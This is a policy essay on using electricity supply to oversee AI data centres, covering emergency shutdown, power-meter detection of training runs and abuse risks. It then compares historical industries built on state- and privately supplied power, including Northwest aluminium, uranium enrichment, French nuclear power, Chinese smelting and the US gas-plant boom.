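The most drastic way to govern a data centre through its electricity supply is to shut that supply off. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* advises local governments to write into a data centre's energy approval the right to reduce or temporarily shut off its energy, so that they can protect homes and city services in an emergency such as a heatwave.

Stopping a dangerous AI system by cutting its power would be harder. If criminals were using one to attack hospitals' computers, officials would need legal authority to cut power for reasons unrelated to the grid. They would also need to know which site was running the system and what else ran there, since the same building might host a hospital's records.

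Even then, the cut might not work, because backup generators like those that took over during PJM's July disturbance would start if officials disconnected a site, and operators can legally install them. Officials would also have to cut the power gradually to avoid destabilising the grid.

Koopmanschap and Barten also treat shutdown as a last resort, but they assume that inspectors already have access to the site. If all the chips are in a known building, someone inside can cut power to them all from a single point. A switch between the generators and the chips would cut off backup power too, but installing it requires an inspection agreement, which a grid connection doesn't provide.

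### What a power meter can show

Critics object that an electricity meter shows how much power a site draws but not what its chips are computing. This is true of ordinary utility meters, which typically record energy use every 15 minutes or every hour. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether better instruments could reveal more about the computation.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that power draw might help inspectors tell whether a model is being developed or run for users. They presented it as one check among several, including cameras, site inspections and suppliers' records.

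Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried this on one Nvidia H200 chip. They clamped a probe around its power cables and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or ran one of 17 language models or did one of 25 other kinds of work. A program then sorted the samples into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. The probe has to be next to the chip, so inspectors would need access inside the data centre.

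Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter where power enters the facility. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power demand rises and falls in a steady rhythm. A program that followed this rhythm detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data.

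It also raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute periods without training, or about three a day at a site monitored constantly. Combining the periods over a whole day reduced this to 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a utility would have to install a new one. The method detects a rhythm, not training itself, so other work can set it off and a determined operator can sometimes hide training from it.

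Critics can also cite *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which found that power measurements alone only weakly constrain estimates of how much computing an operator has done. Power meters therefore seem useful for helping inspectors decide where to look more closely, under an agreement that already gives them access, but they are a poor basis for punishing anyone.

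### Limits that fall on everyone

Rules on electricity also affect people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer monitoring chips partly for this reason. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity was used for work other than AI. Some data centres also run classified government networks, which makes inspections politically difficult.

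AI's share has grown since then, and the largest new campuses do little besides AI work. A rule that applied only above several hundred megawatts would therefore affect far fewer non-AI data centres than one that applied above 20 megawatts. But it would miss smaller sites, which become more important as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises bans and caps more generally. ITIF argues that critics often point to real strains on the grid but choose blunt remedies when technical fixes exist. This is a good argument against capping data centres to protect the grid, especially since flexible demand could make room for many more of them. It doesn't apply to Sanders's argument, because improving the grid would not make AI products safer.

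### Public consent

Supporters also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that the public is entitled to ask for safeguards in return for what AI companies want from it. Carson estimates that modernising the American grid could cost a trillion dollars or more. Companies are asking the public to help pay for this, or to accept a nuclear plant nearby, for a technology that most Americans distrust.

The institutions for such a bargain already exist. Energy regulators take public comments and give reasons for their decisions, which companies can challenge in court. An agency created to license AI would have to develop its procedures from nothing. But energy regulators know about power lines and prices, and few people would trust them to judge an AI model. They could help enforce safety rules, but a different body would have to write those rules.

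The political demand for a bargain grew during 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, in which data centres were a major issue. On 17 November, a group of current and newly elected House Democrats called for Congress to pass the moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had called for one the week before (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). Any bill that does not pass by early January will have to start again in the new Congress, and President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto any bill that passes.

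Supporters of a moratorium have different aims. In a statement on his office's page *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Senator Sanders presented it as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. Chellie Pingree, a Democratic representative from Maine, complained about energy costs, strain on the grid, and dirty air and water. A company could address Pingree's complaints by covering its own energy and grid costs and cleaning up its turbines, without any oversight of its models.

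The two aims can conflict. Hawley also co-sponsored the GRID Act, which would require data centres to have their own power source so that households don't pay for them. That might lower bills, but it would also remove the grid connections through which a government might monitor or restrict AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such policies could make off-grid power normal, and so make data centres easier to conceal. The GRID Act would offset this a little by requiring data centres to disclose their present and future utility use.

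### The risk of abuse

A government that can withhold electricity from an unsafe AI company can also withhold it to punish a company whose chatbot embarrasses ministers, or to help a politically connected competitor. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. Measuring electricity use carries some of the same risks. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design of the neural networks running on them, so measurements taken for inspection could also be used for spying.

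Recent American experience gives some reason to worry. The Energy Department kept renewing its emergency order for the Campbell coal plant, and President Trump dismissed directors of the TVA, whose board votes on large new loads. Neither action targeted an AI company, but together they show that emergency powers can last and that elected leaders can quickly change who decides.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use controls on compute only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs, and review the controls regularly. For electricity, a law could also require an AI regulator to publish its reasons before a utility acts, let the affected company appeal to a court, and make every order expire unless the legislature renews it.

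These safeguards suit reporting rules and conditions on new connections, where a few weeks' delay does little harm. They are much less suited to emergency shutdowns, because officials would have to act before a court could hear the case. Based on revenue estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 1 GW site earns roughly $65 million a day. A company wrongly disconnected for a week could lose more than $450 million, and the prospect of compensating it might make officials hesitate in a real emergency.

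## Industries that grew on power built by governments

Governments supplied power to industries that use a lot of electricity long before AI. Four cases have records long enough to judge: aluminium in the American Pacific Northwest, uranium enrichment in the 1950s, French industry after the nuclear programme of 1974, and Chinese aluminium since 2000. In each case, something other than state-built power may explain the industry's growth, such as cheap capital, a guaranteed buyer or technology from abroad.

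### Dams in search of customers

Smelters make aluminium by passing a strong electric current through dissolved ore, day and night, so companies build them where power is cheap. The US government did not have smelters in mind when it built Bonneville Dam on the Columbia River, which opened in 1938. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, J.D. Ross, who first ran the agency that sold the dam's power, wanted to keep smelters out because they used a lot of electricity and employed few people.

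Congress then complained that the agency earned too little. Ross died in March 1939. That December his successor, Paul Raver, agreed to supply the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa), then the country's only producer of new aluminium, with 32.5 megawatts around the clock for a smelter at Vancouver, Washington. The price was about $5 per megawatt-hour, according to Hanners (2024), a history of the region's smelters by a former smelter electrician.

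The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) also needed to attract demand for its power. By January 1942, less than nine years after Congress created it, the TVA had ten dams with 837 megawatts of capacity. *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley* (Neuburger, 2024) explains that the TVA first set its prices too low to cover its costs, expecting cheap power to attract enough demand for those prices to cover them. It did. Chinese grid companies now build lines before customers arrive, similarly betting that demand will follow.

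The Second World War brought the demand in the Northwest. The Monthly Review's *The Aluminum Industry* (1957), a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that American output rose from 164,000 short tons in 1939 to more than 920,000 in 1943. The Northwest had made no aluminium before the war, but it produced 28 per cent of the 1943 total. A ton then required roughly 20 megawatt-hours, so the region's smelters used nearly 600 megawatts around the clock. By 1944, Bonneville and Grand Coulee, a larger dam upstream, had a combined capacity of about 1,300 megawatts. The two had cost roughly $250 million.

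The federal government also paid for most of the new smelters. It began its programme in June 1941, enlarged it in early 1942, and had all nine plants running by mid-1943. The plants cost $184 million and could produce about 669,000 tons a year, according to a table in the 1950 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*.

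Besides power, the government supplied the capital and bought much of the metal, while Alcoa designed eight of the nine smelters. The dams clearly determined the location, since the Northwest was one of the few regions with electricity to spare. Two wartime smelters in California closed permanently after the war because they could have obtained enough power only through rationing. In 1950 the court judged that a smelter could not compete if it paid more than $4 per megawatt-hour on average.

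Despite cheap power, national production fell to 410,000 tons in 1946 after military orders stopped. Strikes and shortages of materials and power also contributed. The Korean War brought back guaranteed demand. The government offered tax advantages, loan guarantees and promises to buy metal, and the three main producers agreed to supply it with about 3 million tons by September 1955, according to Hanners (2018).

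By the 1960s the Northwest had ten smelters, with about 40 per cent of American capacity and 6 to 7 per cent of the world's. They employed around 11,000 people and used 3,150 megawatts around the clock, or nearly 300 kilowatts per worker, so Ross had been right about the jobs. But the smelters paid their way for decades. Speakers at a 2005 public meeting recalled that the smelters' payments had kept other customers' rates down and helped justify building more dams (Bonneville Power Administration, *Direct Service Industries Open Forum*, 2005).

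### How war plants ended Alcoa's monopoly

Alcoa owned the metal it made with federal power, and cheap public electricity at first did nothing to weaken its dominance of the industry. Patents protected the company until 1909, and after that it kept rivals out through its bauxite deposits and power sites and by expanding ahead of demand. Time's *More Aluminum* noted in 1941 that Alcoa was relying heavily on electricity from the TVA and Bonneville for its new plants.

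Alcoa's first competitor, the aluminium foil maker Reynolds Metals, entered smelting with a government loan. It pledged its existing factories as security and had a smelter running in Alabama by May 1941. By the end of 1944 the government was the largest owner of smelters, although Alcoa operated more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity, including most of the government's plants.

The Justice Department sued Alcoa for monopoly in 1937. In 1945 an appeals court found that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market for new aluminium, but it put off any remedy until the government had disposed of its war plants. A 1944 law required officials to sell the plants in a way that encouraged competition. *Second break-up* (Hanners 2017) describes officials who had fought Alcoa for a decade and saw the sales as a chance to weaken its monopoly.

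Few companies wanted the plants. Nobody knew how much aluminium would sell in peacetime, and a smelter needs alumina, the refined ore. The government owned a large alumina plant at Hurricane Creek, Arkansas, but the plant used a process that Alcoa had patented, so no one else could run it without a licence. After long negotiations, Alcoa granted one without charging royalties, probably because the court hearing the lawsuit against the company could still break it up.

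With alumina secured, Reynolds took over eight plants, and the industrialist Henry Kaiser, who had never made aluminium, took four. They leased most of the plants at first. Time's *Aluminum Kaiser Buys* reports that Kaiser later paid $36 million for three that had cost the government $90 million to build. The government accepted the loss to create a competitor.

| | Alcoa | Reynolds | Kaiser | Government |
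|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelting capacity owned, end of 1944 | 35% | 7% | None | 58% |
| New aluminium produced, 1947 | 56% | 28% | 16% | None |
| New aluminium produced, January to September 1949 | 51% | 28% | 20% | None |

In 1950 the court declined to break up Alcoa, partly because its rivals were gaining ground. But the plant sales had replaced a monopoly with a few large companies, which *George David Smith Presentation* calls an oligopoly. Reynolds and Kaiser had bought their smelters at a discount, while later entrants had to pay full price for new ones, so the Korean War expansion went mainly to the three established firms.

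Washington influenced who controlled the industry by owning the smelters, suing the monopolist and obtaining a licence for the technology that newcomers lacked. Selling electricity to the industry had given it little such influence.

### When the cheap power ran out

The Northwest's advantage began to disappear in the 1970s, when public utilities backed by Bonneville started building five nuclear power plants. Costs rose sharply, and the utilities finished only one plant. Bonneville raised its rates by nearly 250 per cent between 1979 and 1983. The smelters had been paying especially low prices, and their rates rose more. The Los Angeles Times' *Battling Rising Electrical Rates* reports that their power went from 0.31 to 2.49 cents per kilowatt-hour, an eightfold rise. Kaiser cancelled a $600 million modernisation of its Spokane plant.

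In 1996 and 1997 the smelters gave up part of their long-term supply from Bonneville to buy power on the wholesale market, which was then cheaper. In 2000 and 2001 a drought and a breakdown in California's electricity market pushed wholesale prices up ten- to twentyfold or more. Bonneville had about 8,000 megawatts to meet an expected demand of 11,000, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BPA buys back power from another aluminum company*.

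The price spike made electricity worth far more than the aluminium it could produce. A tonne then took about 15 megawatt-hours to make and sold for roughly $1,500, so each megawatt-hour produced about $100 of metal. Living Economics, a teaching site that relies on a newspaper report, says that in December 2000 Kaiser's Mead smelter sold back electricity for $555 per megawatt-hour that it had contracted to buy from Bonneville at $22.50, earning about $47 million. At that resale price, the electricity for one tonne was worth more than $8,000. Mead was one of the war plants that Kaiser had bought at a discount, so the government was paying a company to give back public power that it would have used in a smelter the public had built.

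Bonneville got a much better deal from Reynolds, whose contract did not let it resell its power, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BPA buys back 420 Mw from smelter*. In June 2001 Bonneville agreed to pay other smelter owners $20 per megawatt-hour to keep their plants shut, and part of the money went to workers' wages, according to GlobeSt's *Smelter Owner Agrees to Stay Offline* (2001).

By that summer all ten smelters had closed or were barely running. Alcoa and another company offered to build gas plants and share the output with Bonneville, but the talks failed over costs and prices. Alcoa stopped production at Wenatchee, Washington, in December 2015 and at Ferndale, the last working smelter in the region, in 2020.

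The spike finished off an industry already weakened by old smelters and competition from newer plants abroad with cheaper labour and power. Evidence from other American regions suggests that public power was not the main cause, and that the price of power mattered more than whether a government or a company had generated it. Hanners (2020) reports that four of the five smelters on the Gulf Coast, which depended on natural gas, had closed by 1987 after gas prices rose. Smelters in the Ohio Valley, which paid $18 to $30 per megawatt-hour for coal power, did much better.

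### Uranium and a race between builders

In the 1950s the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers to raise the share of the isotope that bombs and reactors use. The pumps ran constantly and used enormous amounts of electricity. In October 1950, a few months into the Korean War, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear weapons programme, chose a site for an enrichment plant near Paducah, Kentucky. In 1952 it added another near Portsmouth, Ohio, as part of an expansion that cost about $2 billion, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum.

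The government owned these plants and the uranium they produced, but private contractors ran them. Union Carbide ran Paducah, as Y-12's *A look back at Union Carbide's [first] 20 Years in Nuclear Energy* (2012) recounts, and the tyre maker Goodyear ran Portsmouth.

The AEC got its electricity from both the TVA and private utilities, so of the four cases, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison of public and private supply.

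| Power plants | Owner | Start | Completion | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shawnee, for Paducah | TVA | Authorised January 1951 | First unit April 1953, tenth October 1956 | Within the estimate of $147.50 |
| Joppa, for Paducah | Five private utilities | Contract in 1950 | Due three months before Shawnee, but started later | Estimate rose from $126 to $184 |
| Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek, for Portsmouth | 15 private utilities | Contract in October 1952 | Both running in 1955 | About $161, including transmission lines |

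The dates for Shawnee come from the TVA. The account of its race with Joppa comes from a lecture by the TVA's chairman, Gordon Clapp, which Time reported. Newspapers had expected the private companies building Joppa to win. Clapp said that both builders had late equipment and labour trouble, yet Shawnee's first unit was running two years and three months after construction began, while Joppa's smokestacks were still "clean and cold". Clapp had an interest in telling the story this way, but the dates at least are easy to check.

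The Portsmouth plants weaken the conclusion that public builders are faster. Fifteen investor-owned utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation on 1 October 1952 and signed a contract with the AEC two weeks later. Both of its power plants, with a combined capacity of 2,390 megawatts, were operating by 1955. The Department of Energy's *Role of PORTS in Cold War History* (2017) puts the total investment at $385 million, including 776 circuit miles of high-voltage line, which gives the $161 per kilowatt in the table. That is not much more than Shawnee's estimate, which probably did not include long lines.

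The utilities could move that fast because the government had promised to buy 1,800 megawatts continuously for 25 years. Few private investors see demand so certain. Public and private builders both supplied the AEC within about three years, so the guaranteed buyer probably explains the speed better than who owned the power plants. Priority for materials would have helped too. According to the historian Richard Rhodes, as quoted in the reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, the construction programme consumed 34 per cent of the country's stainless steel and more than 11 per cent of its nickel.

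Rhodes also found that the AEC used 6.7 per cent of all American electricity by 1957. All American data centres used about 4.4 per cent in 2023. A democracy with mostly private utilities could thus direct a large share of its power to one strategic technology, although it did so during the Cold War and the government was the customer.

The TVA built eight coal plants in the 1950s. One of them, Kingston in Tennessee, was the largest known steam plant in the world when it was finished, according to TVA's *The Kingston Steam Plant* (1965). Private utilities nearby saw this expansion as a threat. After a decade of argument, Congress stopped funding the TVA's power programme in 1959, let it borrow by issuing bonds, and barred it from selling power outside a fixed territory, a limit Neuburger calls the "fence".

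The power plants outlasted the enrichment plants they supplied. Enrichment moved to centrifuges, which spin the gas and use a small fraction of the electricity that the older process needed. The government ended its contract with the Ohio Valley company in 2003, and the company's owners now take all the power. Paducah stopped enriching uranium in 2013, and the TVA lost its largest customer, according to the Times Free Press article *TVA suffers blow, loses biggest customer*.

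### France after 1974

France has come closer than any other Western democracy to planning its whole electricity supply in peacetime. Oil produced about two-fifths of French electricity when oil prices quadrupled. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that the state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), would order 13 large reactors within two years. Parliament did not vote on the plan. More orders followed, and by the end of 1990 France had about 53 GW of capacity from 51 running reactors of this type, a few of them ordered before Messmer's announcement. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from less than a tenth to about three-quarters.

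EDF financed the reactors by borrowing heavily, much of it abroad, with the state's backing. France's national audit court later estimated that building all 58 reactors cost about €83 billion in 2010 prices, or about €1,300 per kilowatt. Some of the last reactors cost much more per kilowatt than the first ones.

Imported technology made the quick start possible. France had given up on its own reactor design in 1969, and Framatome built the new reactors under licence from the American company Westinghouse. But American utilities could buy the same technology directly, and they cancelled more than 100 reactors when demand slowed and costs rose. The Northwest's public utilities finished one of their five reactors. Neither the imported design nor public ownership alone can therefore explain the French result. France also had a single national buyer that ordered near-identical reactors in long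 series, and a government willing to keep building after demand fell short of forecasts.

French electricity demand fell well short of forecasts, so EDF looked for customers, much as Bonneville and the TVA had done. It promoted electric heating in homes, and by 1990 France was exporting about 45 TWh a year. EDF also supplied heavy industry, including the Eurodif uranium enrichment plant, which France owned jointly with several other countries and which could use the output of about three reactors. In 1991 the aluminium company Pechiney, then owned by the state, opened a smelter at Dunkirk on a long-term EDF contract that tied the price of power to the price of aluminium.

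Dunkirk became the largest smelter in the European Union, but older French smelters closed, and France produced roughly as much aluminium in 2000 as in 1980. Pechiney and the Dunkirk plant have since passed into foreign ownership. The French programme replaced oil and supplied reliable power, but it did much less to create new industry. Abundant state-built electricity brought growth only where companies had other reasons to invest.

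### Chinese aluminium since 2000

China made about 3 million tonnes of aluminium in 2000, roughly an eighth of the world's output. By 2024 it was making about 44 million tonnes, or nearly 60 per cent. At around 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, its smelters now use close to 600 TWh a year, more than the 485 TWh that all the world's data centres used in 2025. The output added since 2000 needs about 63 GW of continuous supply.

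Much of the growth in China's aluminium industry happened against the central government's wishes, so it is weaker evidence for state direction than it might look. Beijing tried to restrain investment in aluminium from about 2003 because it feared overcapacity and wasted energy. Local governments wanted the jobs and tax revenue, so they helped companies get land and approvals.

Private companies then built their own power supply. The best-known is Weiqiao, a textile group in Shandong province that had built coal plants for its mills. It began smelting aluminium with its own electricity, delivered over its own local grid, and so avoided most of the charges that state grid customers pay. Within about a decade its subsidiary China Hongqiao had become the world's largest aluminium producer, ahead of the state-owned Chalco. Other private groups also built power plants for their own smelters in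 Shandong and later in Xinjiang, where coal is very cheap.

No reliable figure exists for the total cost, because dozens of companies and local governments shared it. Chinese builders put up smelters for well under half of what Western companies paid per tonne of capacity, and loans from state-owned banks kept financing cheap. Guaranteed demand is a weaker explanation, because the state did not promise to buy the metal, although its spending on railways, housing and power lines ensured a huge market. Foreign technology mattered earlier, when China bought a modern smelter from Japan around 1980, but by the 2000s Chinese design institutes had improved on it enough that local companies no longer needed foreign help.

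The Chinese state contributed cheap capital, a construction boom and tolerant local officials, while private firms supplied much of the electricity. The government still controlled how much these firms could produce, even when they generated their own power. In 2017 the authorities capped national aluminium capacity at about 45 million tonnes and ordered Weiqiao to close 2.7 million tonnes of capacity built without proper approval. Weiqiao then moved part of its production to the south-western province of Yunnan to use hydropower. When drought reduced the rivers there in 2022 and 2023, the provincial government ordered smelters to cut their electricity use.

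### Why aluminium is an imperfect guide to AI

Aluminium is the industry people most often compare with AI data centres, because both draw large, steady amounts of power. But electricity is a far larger part of aluminium's cost. A 1 GW smelter would make about 600,000 tonnes a year and cost perhaps $4 billion to build in a Western country. A gas plant to supply it would cost a few billion more, so a government that provided the power would pay for roughly a third to a half of the project. An AI campus of the same size costs about $27 billion, according to Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, and the same gas plant would add only about a tenth to that.

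The gap in revenue is even wider. At a generous aluminium price of $3,000 a tonne, a modern smelter earns a little over $200 for each megawatt-hour it uses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' revenue estimates imply about $2,700 for an AI data centre. An AI company could therefore have paid $555 per megawatt-hour and kept running through the price spike that shut the Northwest's smelters. Smelters were built where power was cheap, but for data centres, getting power quickly matters more than its price.

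Aluminium ore was also much easier to obtain than advanced chips are. When German submarines cut off shipments of bauxite from South America in 1942, the United States switched to poorer ore from Arkansas and added equipment to refine it. A country that cannot buy the best AI chips can likewise use weaker ones, which takes more electricity, but it still needs a factory that can make them in quantity. No government can open such a factory in the two years that the US government needed to build nine smelters.

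The alumina plant at Hurricane Creek is a closer parallel to the chip problem. The government owned the building and had ore and power, but no new operator could use the plant without Alcoa's patents. Washington could press for a licence because Alcoa was an American company facing an American court. China has no similar leverage over the chip maker TSMC or its Dutch supplier, ASML.

The smelters that Kaiser and Reynolds bought in the 1940s were still running half a century later, so by selling them cheaply the government created lasting competitors. If a government built AI data centres and sold them after a slump, the buyer would get a useful building and a valuable grid connection, but the chips would have lost most of their value.

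Uranium enrichment resembles AI more closely in some ways. It needed a great deal of power and specialised machinery that few countries could build, and the government treated it as vital to national security. But the AEC was the only lawful buyer of the enriched uranium and owned every plant that made it. Private companies own most of today's frontier compute and sell its output on the open market.

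## Industries that grew on power built by private investors

In the 1890s Alcoa, then called the Pittsburgh Reduction Company, became the first customer of a new power plant built by private investors at Niagara Falls. It made a similar bargain more than 40 years later, when it bought power from the federal dam at Bonneville.

Private investors built the power plants in three American cases: Niagara; the gas-plant boom around 2000, which ended in bankruptcies; and Texas wind power, for which the state planned the transmission lines. Governments influenced all three, though less than they influenced the Northwest's smelters or French nuclear power.

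### Factories at Niagara Falls

In 1885 New York State turned the land beside Niagara Falls into a public reservation and cleared away the mills there. A year later the engineer Thomas Evershed proposed drawing water from the river above the reservation through a canal and dropping it down deep shafts onto water wheels. A tunnel more than a mile long would return the water to the river below the falls.

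Bankers including J. P. Morgan backed the scheme, and workers began digging the tunnel in 1890. Evershed had imagined wheels for each factory, but the investors chose a central power station. In 1893 they ordered generators for alternating current, which was easier to send over long distances. The station delivered its first power in 1895, and its electricity reached Buffalo, about 20 miles away, the following year.

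The investors had also bought land for an industrial park, where they promised cheap power to any manufacturer, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2024). The trade-journal article *Distribution of the Electrical Energy from Niagara Falls* reported at the time that the first two companies to sign were the Pittsburgh Reduction Company, which wanted 2,000 horsepower (about 1.5 megawatts), and the Carborundum Company, which made an abrasive. Makers of calcium carbide, caustic soda and graphite followed.

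Nobody could have planned for these customers when Evershed drew up his scheme. Charles Hall discovered the modern way of making aluminium only in 1886, and Edward Acheson first made carborundum in 1891, when the tunnel was already under construction. The investors had expected to sell power to ordinary mills and to Buffalo.

The Electrochemical Society's *Metals and Chemicals* reports that aluminium cost $2 a pound when the company began production, then fell to 75 cents and then 30 cents soon after the move to Niagara. Cheap power can explain only part of that fall. If the early smelters used about 20 kilowatt-hours per pound, twice as much as those of the 1940s, and paid 2 cents for each, electricity would have made up only 40 cents of the $2. Larger output and better methods probably mattered more.

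By 1904 the station had a capacity of about 80 megawatts, a fifteenth of the Abilene campus's. The state had granted the company a charter and water rights, and in 1906 Congress limited how much water power companies could divert, to protect the view of Niagara Falls. In 1956 a rockfall destroyed most of another private station nearby. New York's public power authority replaced it with a much larger plant, which left factories that had come for private power dependent on the state. The new plant was the largest hydropower complex in the Western Hemisphere when it opened in 1961, according to Discover Niagara's *Harnessing Power and Industry*.

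The original investors avoided a crash, but many of the factories later closed, and the town's population has fallen by more than half since 1960. One of the manufacturers, Hooker Chemical, had also buried about 20,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned channel called Love Canal. From 1978 the state and federal governments paid to move hundreds of families away from it.

### The gas-plant boom

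Until the 1990s most American power plants belonged to regulated monopolies, and a 1978 law discouraged them from burning gas. Congress repealed the law's main restrictions in 1987, and in 1996 FERC made utilities carry competitors' electricity over their lines. Between 1995 and 2002, 22 states and the District of Columbia began opening their electricity markets to competition (Hill, *Excessive Entry and Investment in Deregulated Markets*, 2016).

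Independent companies rushed to build power plants. The country added about 4 GW of generating capacity in 1997, 10.5 GW in 1999, 23.5 GW in 2000, 48 GW in 2001 and 55 GW in 2002. The 2002 total is higher than the 51 GW that Lehane counted for 2024, much of it solar. From 1999 to 2002, builders added nearly 140 GW, most of it gas. Using the PJM factors that CSIS used, that much gas capacity would supply about 107 GW at the peak, well above the roughly 76 GW that data centres might demand in 2030.

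According to Hill, gas capacity grew by a net total of more than 250 GW between 1999 and 2006, at a cost of over $240 billion. To estimate how much of the boom came from competition, Hill compared states that opened their markets with states that did not, controlling for demand growth and fuel prices. Between 2000 and 2006, the average state that opened its market built about 600 MW a year more than it otherwise would have.

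That comparison is confounded because states with high electricity prices were more likely to open their markets. The boom also reached states that kept their monopolies. Those in the South added 45 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat from a gas turbine to generate more electricity, compared with 129 GW in the states that had opened their markets.

Hill concludes that companies copied one another. A monopoly utility knew about every plant planned for its territory, but an independent developer did not know how many rivals were about to build for the same customers. Developers mistook their rivals' investments for a sign that the market was good, and falling interest rates made the new plants cheap to finance.

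Two consultants, Seiple and Leitner (2000), foresaw the glut in *US Heading For Merchant Plant Overdevelopment*, warning in September 2000 that some regions could have too much supply as early as the next year. Builders still completed more than 100 GW over the following two years. In 2000 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics office, expected 93 GW of combined-cycle capacity by 2010, far below the actual figure of 239 GW.

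### Who paid for the bust

Developers had designed the new combined-cycle plants to run 50 to 70 per cent of the time. In 2003 the plants ran about 34 per cent of the time, according to EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011). Demand had grown slowly, and Power Magazine reports that gas rose from $2.50 per million British thermal units at the start of 2000 to almost $15.50 in December 2005. After the energy trader Enron collapsed in late 2001, lenders also became reluctant to finance the business, and developers cancelled or shelved about 125 GW of projects.

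Mirant, which ran power plants in 14 states, filed for bankruptcy in July 2003 when it could not refinance $4.9 billion of debt. It was the third large producer to do so in two months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mirant Corp. Files Chapter 11 Papers*. Calpine, which had 92 plants and had become the country's largest buyer of gas, followed in December 2005, the newspaper reported in *Debt-Heavy Calpine Files for Chapter 11*.

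Shareholders and lenders took most of the losses. Mirant's shares fell from about $45 in May 2001 to $1.40 in March 2003. ENR's *As Independent Merchants Reorganize, Power Market Sees Sparks Fly* reports that the utility Entergy paid $170 million for a Louisiana plant that had cost $340 million to build. Under the old system, regulators would probably have let a monopoly charge its customers for much of the cost of such an unneeded plant.

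The loss to society was smaller than the bankruptcies suggest. Hill estimates it at $11.2 billion between 1998 and 2013, less than 5 per cent of the money invested. The plants kept running under new owners, and when shale drilling made gas cheap again, they replaced much of the electricity that coal plants had generated.

### Why the gas boom moved so fast

A combined-cycle gas plant took two to three years from ground-breaking to operation, compared with five to six for a coal plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Displacing Coal with Generation from Existing Natural Gas-Fired Power Plants*. The gas plant also cost roughly half as much per kilowatt. Developers could start with a unit of about 100 megawatts and add more later, and local opposition was weaker than for coal.

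Gas was easy to get because high prices and the 1978 law had cut demand during the 1980s, leaving suppliers with a surplus, and pipeline companies were expanding their networks. Investors who were bidding up internet shares also bought shares in power producers, which gave many developers enough money to build plants without signing any long-term customers.

Few of these conditions still hold in the same form. On-site construction need not take much longer than in 2000, but developers wait years to begin it. GE Vernova had a gas turbine backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Worldwide gas turbine orders passed 100 GW in 2025, the second-highest total on record after the peak of the earlier boom (Luckow, 2026, *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*).

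A shortage of engineering and construction firms limits how fast manufacturers can expand, according to GridLab (2026), an American non-profit that advises on power grids. Grid connection queues are also much longer than they were in the early 2000s.

Gas is plentiful, but spare pipeline capacity varies by region. Pipelines into New England, for example, already run full on the coldest days, so a large new plant there would probably need new pipelines.

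Finance is easier than it was in 2000, at least for plants that serve AI. A large technology company can pay for a plant outright or sign a contract for its output, while many developers in the earlier boom had no buyer. But easier finance has not yet led to much new capacity. In mid-2025 developers planned to add 18.7 GW of combined-cycle plants by 2028 and had started building 4.3 GW, according to EIA's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024* (2025). In 2002 American builders completed about 19 GW of capacity every four months.

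The longer wait also makes another glut harder to avoid, since developers in 2000 badly misjudged demand only about three years ahead.

### Texas wind and the lines the state planned

The best wind in Texas blows across the west and north of the state, far from the large cities. Companies could build wind farms much faster than utilities could build long transmission lines. Utilities would not build lines to places without power plants, and banks hesitated to finance wind farms without lines to connect them.

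In 2005 the Texas legislature ended this stand-off by ordering the state's utility commission to designate "competitive renewable energy zones" and plan lines to them before the wind farms existed. According to Littlechild and Baldick (2026), in *The Significance of the Texas CREZ Process for Transmission Planning Today*, the commission designated five zones in 2007. In 2008 it approved a plan for nearly 3,000 miles of line, enough to carry the output of 18.5 GW of wind, at an estimated cost of almost $5 billion. By the end of January 2014, eight and a half years after the law and five and a half after the plan, companies had essentially finished nearly 3,600 miles for more than $7 billion.

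That is slow compared with building a gas plant but quick for transmission. American companies completed nearly 4,000 miles of high-voltage line in 2013, much of it probably for the Texas zones, but only 322 miles in 2024, according to *Fewer New Miles* (2025), a report by ACEG, which campaigns for more transmission.

The Texas commission divided the lines among existing utilities and newcomers instead of having the state build them. These companies recovered their costs from all electricity users in proportion to their use at the summer peak. The law also let the commission approve a line without the usual proof that customers needed it, so disputes were mostly about routes. In 35 of 44 approvals, the companies, landowners and officials reached or nearly reached agreement.

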